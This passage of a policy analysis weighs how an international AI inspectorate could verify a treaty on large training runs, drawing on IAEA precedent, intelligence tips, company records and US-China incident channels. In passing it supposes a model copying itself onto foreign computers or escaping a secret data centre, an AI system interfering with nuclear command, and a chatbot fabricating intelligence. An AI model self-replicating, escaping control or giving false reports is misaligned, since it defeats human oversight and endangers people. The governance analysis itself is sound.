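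Tamper-resistant recorders inside chips could provide more direct evidence of how much computing the chips had done. They would work like the seals and cameras that the IAEA leaves in declared plants. But a state building a secret data centre would look for chips without them, so manufacturers would have to put them in nearly every advanced chip. This might be one case that requires the major investment *Verification for International AI Governance* expects for some agreements. Millions of older chips would still have no recorder.

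The agency could also make it harder to rewrite records later. Each day, a declared data centre could send it a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code calculated from the files. The code reveals nothing about their contents, but any change to the files would produce a different code. An undeclared site would have sent no fingerprints, so its owner could not use backdated logs as proof of innocence.

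If the treaty also required data centres to keep their training logs, empty drives would be a violation in themselves. Without such a rule, the agency could be unable to say what had happened at a site, as the IAEA was at Parchin. The rule would need to be precise, because companies routinely delete old files for innocent reasons.

The accused state may sometimes start using a system far better than any it has declared. Evaluators could then test the system and ask how the state made it. But the state could have obtained it without a large data centre, by stealing another country's weights or by training a smaller model on a better model's answers. A capable model is therefore weaker evidence of forbidden training than enriched uranium is of enrichment.

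People may be the most useful source. A large training project needs engineers, electricians and managers, who will remember it even after its files are deleted. Interviews helped the IAEA understand Iraq's aluminium tubes and trace the foreign explosives expert in Iran. An AI agency would rely more on interviews than the IAEA does because it would have less physical evidence. It could also be misled by employees who were frightened or had been recruited by a hostile intelligence service.

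Even after a correct finding, an AI agency could never be sure it had every copy of a forbidden model's weights, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure and seal the plutonium they find. The agency could seal or remove the chips, which would make further training and large-scale use much harder. It would therefore have to catch a project early, while the chips were still running. The IAEA took about seven years to get from the archive Israel stole from Iran to a finding against the country, while the agency in the hypothetical case would have 145 days.

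The agency might have fewer visible signs to look for in future. If better methods allowed someone to train an equally dangerous model with 5,000 of the same chips, the site would draw only ten megawatts and fall below the treaty's declaration threshold. It could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, and satellites and the national chip accounts would probably not reveal it. Governments could lower the threshold, but the agency would then have many more sites to check and depend even more on tips.

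## What the role would cost an AI agency's independence

An AI agency that investigated tips would depend on the governments that supplied them and on the companies it inspected. No such agency exists, so any estimate of how much independence it would lose is an inference from older bodies such as the IAEA and UNSCOM. Some of these comparisons are weak because AI differs so much from nuclear material.

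Supporters of the confidential channel would expect the agency to receive warnings that no state would publish, such as a report from an engineer inside a rival's laboratory. Small countries might benefit most. One that noticed suspicious activity in a foreign company's data centre on its territory might be afraid to accuse the United States or China in public but willing to tell a few officials in confidence.

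Critics would object that the agency was lending its credibility to one superpower's case against the other. The consequences could be worse than in the nuclear cases. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so the Council could not punish either. A finding would matter mainly if other governments believed it, or if the accuser used it as a reason to leave the treaty and resume unrestricted development. A false finding could therefore destroy the agreement the agency existed to protect.

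People who would let the agency accept intelligence only under strict rules would want members to be able to check whether it had been fair. Checking would be harder than at the IAEA because of who would make the accusations and who would hold the evidence.

### Accusers who can also be accused

The United States and Israel could give the IAEA intelligence about Iran without much fear of its inspectors, because neither has to accept safeguards on all its own nuclear material. Under an AI treaty, the countries that supply intelligence would probably also be the ones accused. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China make the world's most powerful models. Carnegie and Carson call the United States the leader in collecting intelligence and list China among the other strong collectors. This suggests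 that these two countries would supply many of the best tips and be the subject of most of them.

Each power would have to consider retaliation. In the earlier arithmetic, the confidential channel was worth 5.2 to a state with evidence against a rival. Suppose the state now expects a 70 per cent chance that the rival will respond with its own accusation, causing a loss of 8. The expected loss is 5.6, so the channel is worth −0.4 and the state stays silent. Fear of retaliation would discourage serious accusations as well as frivolous ones. The two powers might even tacitly agree to report only on other countries.

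The agency would also find it harder to hide who had made an accusation. More than ten states contributed to the IAEA's file on Iran, but if the AI agency began asking questions about a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would assume that the tip came from Washington. Confidentiality could still protect the engineer who supplied the information, but it would do little to hide which government passed it on. Naming that government to the agency's members would therefore do less harm than naming an accuser does at the IAEA.

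Electronic security would be a bigger problem. Other organizations can tolerate break-ins by a few skilled states as long as everyone else stays out, but the states able to break into an AI agency would probably include the two its secrets were about.

### Evidence that belongs to companies

A dispute in September 2026 shows where much of the evidence would be. The US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies sent millions of requests to American models, partly through resellers that disguised the customers. The agencies thought the companies did this "likely with Chinese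 government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

Distillation broke the American companies' terms of use but no treaty, so an AI agency might have had no authority to investigate. But anyone who wanted to check the accusation would have needed the companies' customer records and an explanation of how they detect distillation. The agency could rely on these companies for evidence in one case and have to investigate them in another.

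The American agencies also had a good reason to go public. They wanted to tell other organizations how to protect themselves, and a confidential report to inspectors would not have reached them.

Carnegie and Carson treat company secrets as a second kind of sensitive information, alongside intelligence. Disclosing them can do harm because competitors can use what they learn. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, saying this would put them at a disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real business secrets or hiding a violation. Inspectors would face the same uncertainty if an AI company refused to show them its training code.

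Governments can order companies on their territory to hand over information, but Carnegie and Carson note that an international organization has little power to force a firm like Boeing to do so. Unless a treaty gave the AI agency its own right to company records, the agency would have to get them through the government it was investigating.

Other organizations have had mixed results with company secrets. Carnegie and Carson found that firms' sensitive data reached the World Trade Organization more often after it improved its confidentiality rules. At a body that arbitrates investment disputes, however, leaks and a crisis of legitimacy led to weaker protection. A leak from an AI agency could do more harm than either case suggests. If it revealed a better training method, competitors could use it to build stronger models, and the agency would have sped up the development it was supposed to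 limit.

### Experts from the inspected firms

Few people can read the records of a frontier training run and notice that something is missing. Most of them probably learned to do it at the companies the agency would inspect. Some would own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. These claims about the labour market are inferences, but UNSCOM's experience with inspectors on loan from governments is a reason to take divided loyalties seriously.

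The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, argues that a country with its own frontier AI laboratories could inspect them too leniently, or use inspections to learn rivals' methods. It therefore wants countries without such laboratories, including Australia, to lead verification. It admits that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia would not be fully independent of AI companies either, since its government has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations.

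The agency could make staff sell their shares, bar them from inspecting a former employer for several years, and put people of different nationalities on each team. But AI methods change quickly, and an expert who left the industry three years ago might not recognize a new way to hide a training run.

### What each safeguard would cost

Some possible safeguards have a record at other organizations, but none has been through a dispute over AI.

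| Safeguard | Evidence from elsewhere | What is still inference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information flows only inward | UNMOVIC had this rule and still received tips | Whether the rule could survive an urgent danger |
| Record of who supplied what | Iran obtained confidential IAEA papers, so records can leak | Whether suppliers would accept a permanent record |
| Hearing for the accused | Chemical weapons rules put the inspection first, but no state is known to have used them | How to hear a company as well as a state |
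| Independent evidence for every finding | The IAEA's own samples showed undeclared uranium in Iran | Whether software leaves enough evidence |
| The agency's own means of collection | The test-ban treaty has a network of monitoring stations | Whether similar monitoring would work for data centres |
| Funding spread across members | The IAEA rejected American claims about Iraq despite relying on American money | Whether the largest powers would accept less influence |

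A rule that information flows only into the agency, like the one Blix adopted for UNMOVIC, would make it harder for a government to use AI inspectors as spies. It could also stop inspectors from giving an urgent warning. If they discovered that a model had copied itself onto computers in other countries, a strict rule would bar them from telling the owners of those computers. The treaty could allow safety warnings if the agency sent them to every member at the same time, but each warning would reveal something about the laboratory where the problem began. The rule would also deny governments that supply intelligence the feedback they need to improve their next tip.

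The agency could record the supplier and date of every tip and what inspectors later found. An outside auditor could use this record to check whether several reports came from one government, how often each supplier had been right, and whether accusations tended to arrive just before important negotiations. This would help prevent the double counting that may have affected the Iran file. But the record would also be a prime target for spies. The agency could keep it on a computer with no outside connection and use codes for suppliers, but these measures would slow its analysts down and wouldn't stop a bribed official from leaking it. Even published totals could reveal too much if nearly all the tips came from two governments, because each could subtract its own tips to estimate how many the other had supplied.

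The accused should get a hearing only after the first inspection, because a model can disappear in seconds. Both the company and its government would need to take part, since the company would know more about the facts and might suffer more from the accusation. Carnegie and Carson warn that investors can punish a healthy bank when they misunderstand information about its loans. A rumour of forbidden training could similarly drive away an AI company's customers, so competitors would have a commercial motive to plant false tips. A closed hearing would limit that damage, but outsiders would have to trust a process they could not watch.

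A rule requiring independent evidence for every finding would do the most to answer the charge of laundering, since the agency could not simply repeat an accusation. But more cheating would go undetected. In an invented example, the agency receives 40 tips, half of them true. Without the rule, it endorses 16 true tips and six false ones, so 73 per cent of its findings are right. With the rule, it endorses nine true tips and one false one, so 90 per cent are right, but it misses 11 violations instead of four. The actual increase in missed violations could be large for AI because deleted software leaves so little evidence. The agency should be free to report that a case is unresolved, so that members do not mistake a lack of proof for innocence.

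The agency would also have to decide what evidence counts as independent. If the United States accused a Chinese company, sales records from the American chip designer Nvidia would come from a firm under American law, and records from a Chinese power company would come from one under Chinese law. Neither would be fully independent, but if both pointed to the same undeclared site, the agency would have good evidence, because the two sides would have had opposite reasons to falsify their records.

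An agency that could find suspicious sites itself would be less affected by selective disclosure. But governments rarely let international organizations gather their own intelligence, and Carnegie and Carson note that the few exceptions, such as drones for UN peacekeepers, remain controversial.

Monitoring equipment at known sites might be more acceptable than spying. Australia hosts 21 facilities in the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, according to the Lowy Institute. An AI agency could install power meters at declared data centres and buy satellite images to look for undeclared ones. Companies might object that the meters would reveal when they were training a new model. The meters would miss any secret site, though they could show that a declared data centre was doing more than its owner admitted.

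Spreading an AI agency's funding across its members would make it less vulnerable to any one of them leaving. If a member that pays a share s of the budget withdraws, the others have to pay s ÷ (1 − s) more on average to replace the money. For a member paying 25 per cent, as the United States does at the IAEA, the increase is a third. If no member could pay more than 10 per cent, the increase would be at most about 11 per cent. But smaller countries would have to pay more from the start, and the major powers might resent having less influence over the agency. The agency would also have to buy its own computing power, because accepting free use of a cloud company's chips would make it dependent on a business it might need to inspect. Repeating part of a training run can require a lot of chips.

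If members would accept only one of these safeguards, the evidence rule would be the best choice because it directly affects whether a finding is correct. Most of the others prevent misuse or help members notice it. But the agency would still investigate mainly what its suppliers chose to report unless it could also find sites itself.

### Warning the rival directly

Governments could avoid these problems by talking to each other directly. On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

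Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has since described the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The channel is therefore meant for admitting accidents rather than making accusations. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She sees them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

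Speed is the main advantage. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No inspectorate could investigate in that time.

A quick call might prevent mistakes like a reported near miss in spring 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary citing CNN, says an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst realized the intelligence was baseless. An inspectorate could have received the same false report as a tip, so an AI agency would need to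 ask suppliers whether an AI system had produced any of their evidence.

A government could also accuse its rival directly and in private. The rival already knows whether it is guilty, so the accuser can leave out many of the details an inspectorate would need. If the accusation is true, the rival may stop without the embarrassment of a public finding. But the rival learns from even a vague warning that someone is watching, and it may move the project somewhere safer. Other countries learn nothing, and the accuser can trade its silence for concessions on something else. An inspectorate is better suited to hidden cheating because it can investigate before the accused knows exactly what the accuser has learned.

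The American and Chinese governments also have a poor record of direct contact. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings, an American research institute. The talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An international agency with permanent staff would be less exposed to an election in one country, though a major power could still leave it.

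The new channel also has unresolved problems. Huxiu reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want the United States alone to define such threats. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan. Companies run most of the models, so they may know about an incident before their governments do.

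Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Talks have so far continued despite such disputes and the accusations of distillation, so the two governments do not need to trust each other to continue them.

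A government could use both an AI agency and a direct channel to a rival, sending warnings about accidents to the rival and reports of suspected violations to the agency's inspectors. It could also give the agency a digital fingerprint of each direct warning, so that it could later prove what it had told the rival without showing the agency the text at the time.

Some incidents would be both accidents and violations. If a model escaped from a secret data centre, the host government could not give a full warning without revealing the site. A treaty could encourage governments to report such accidents by reducing the penalty for those that do so promptly. But a government that expected inspectors to find its secret site might then report a minor accident just to get the lighter penalty.
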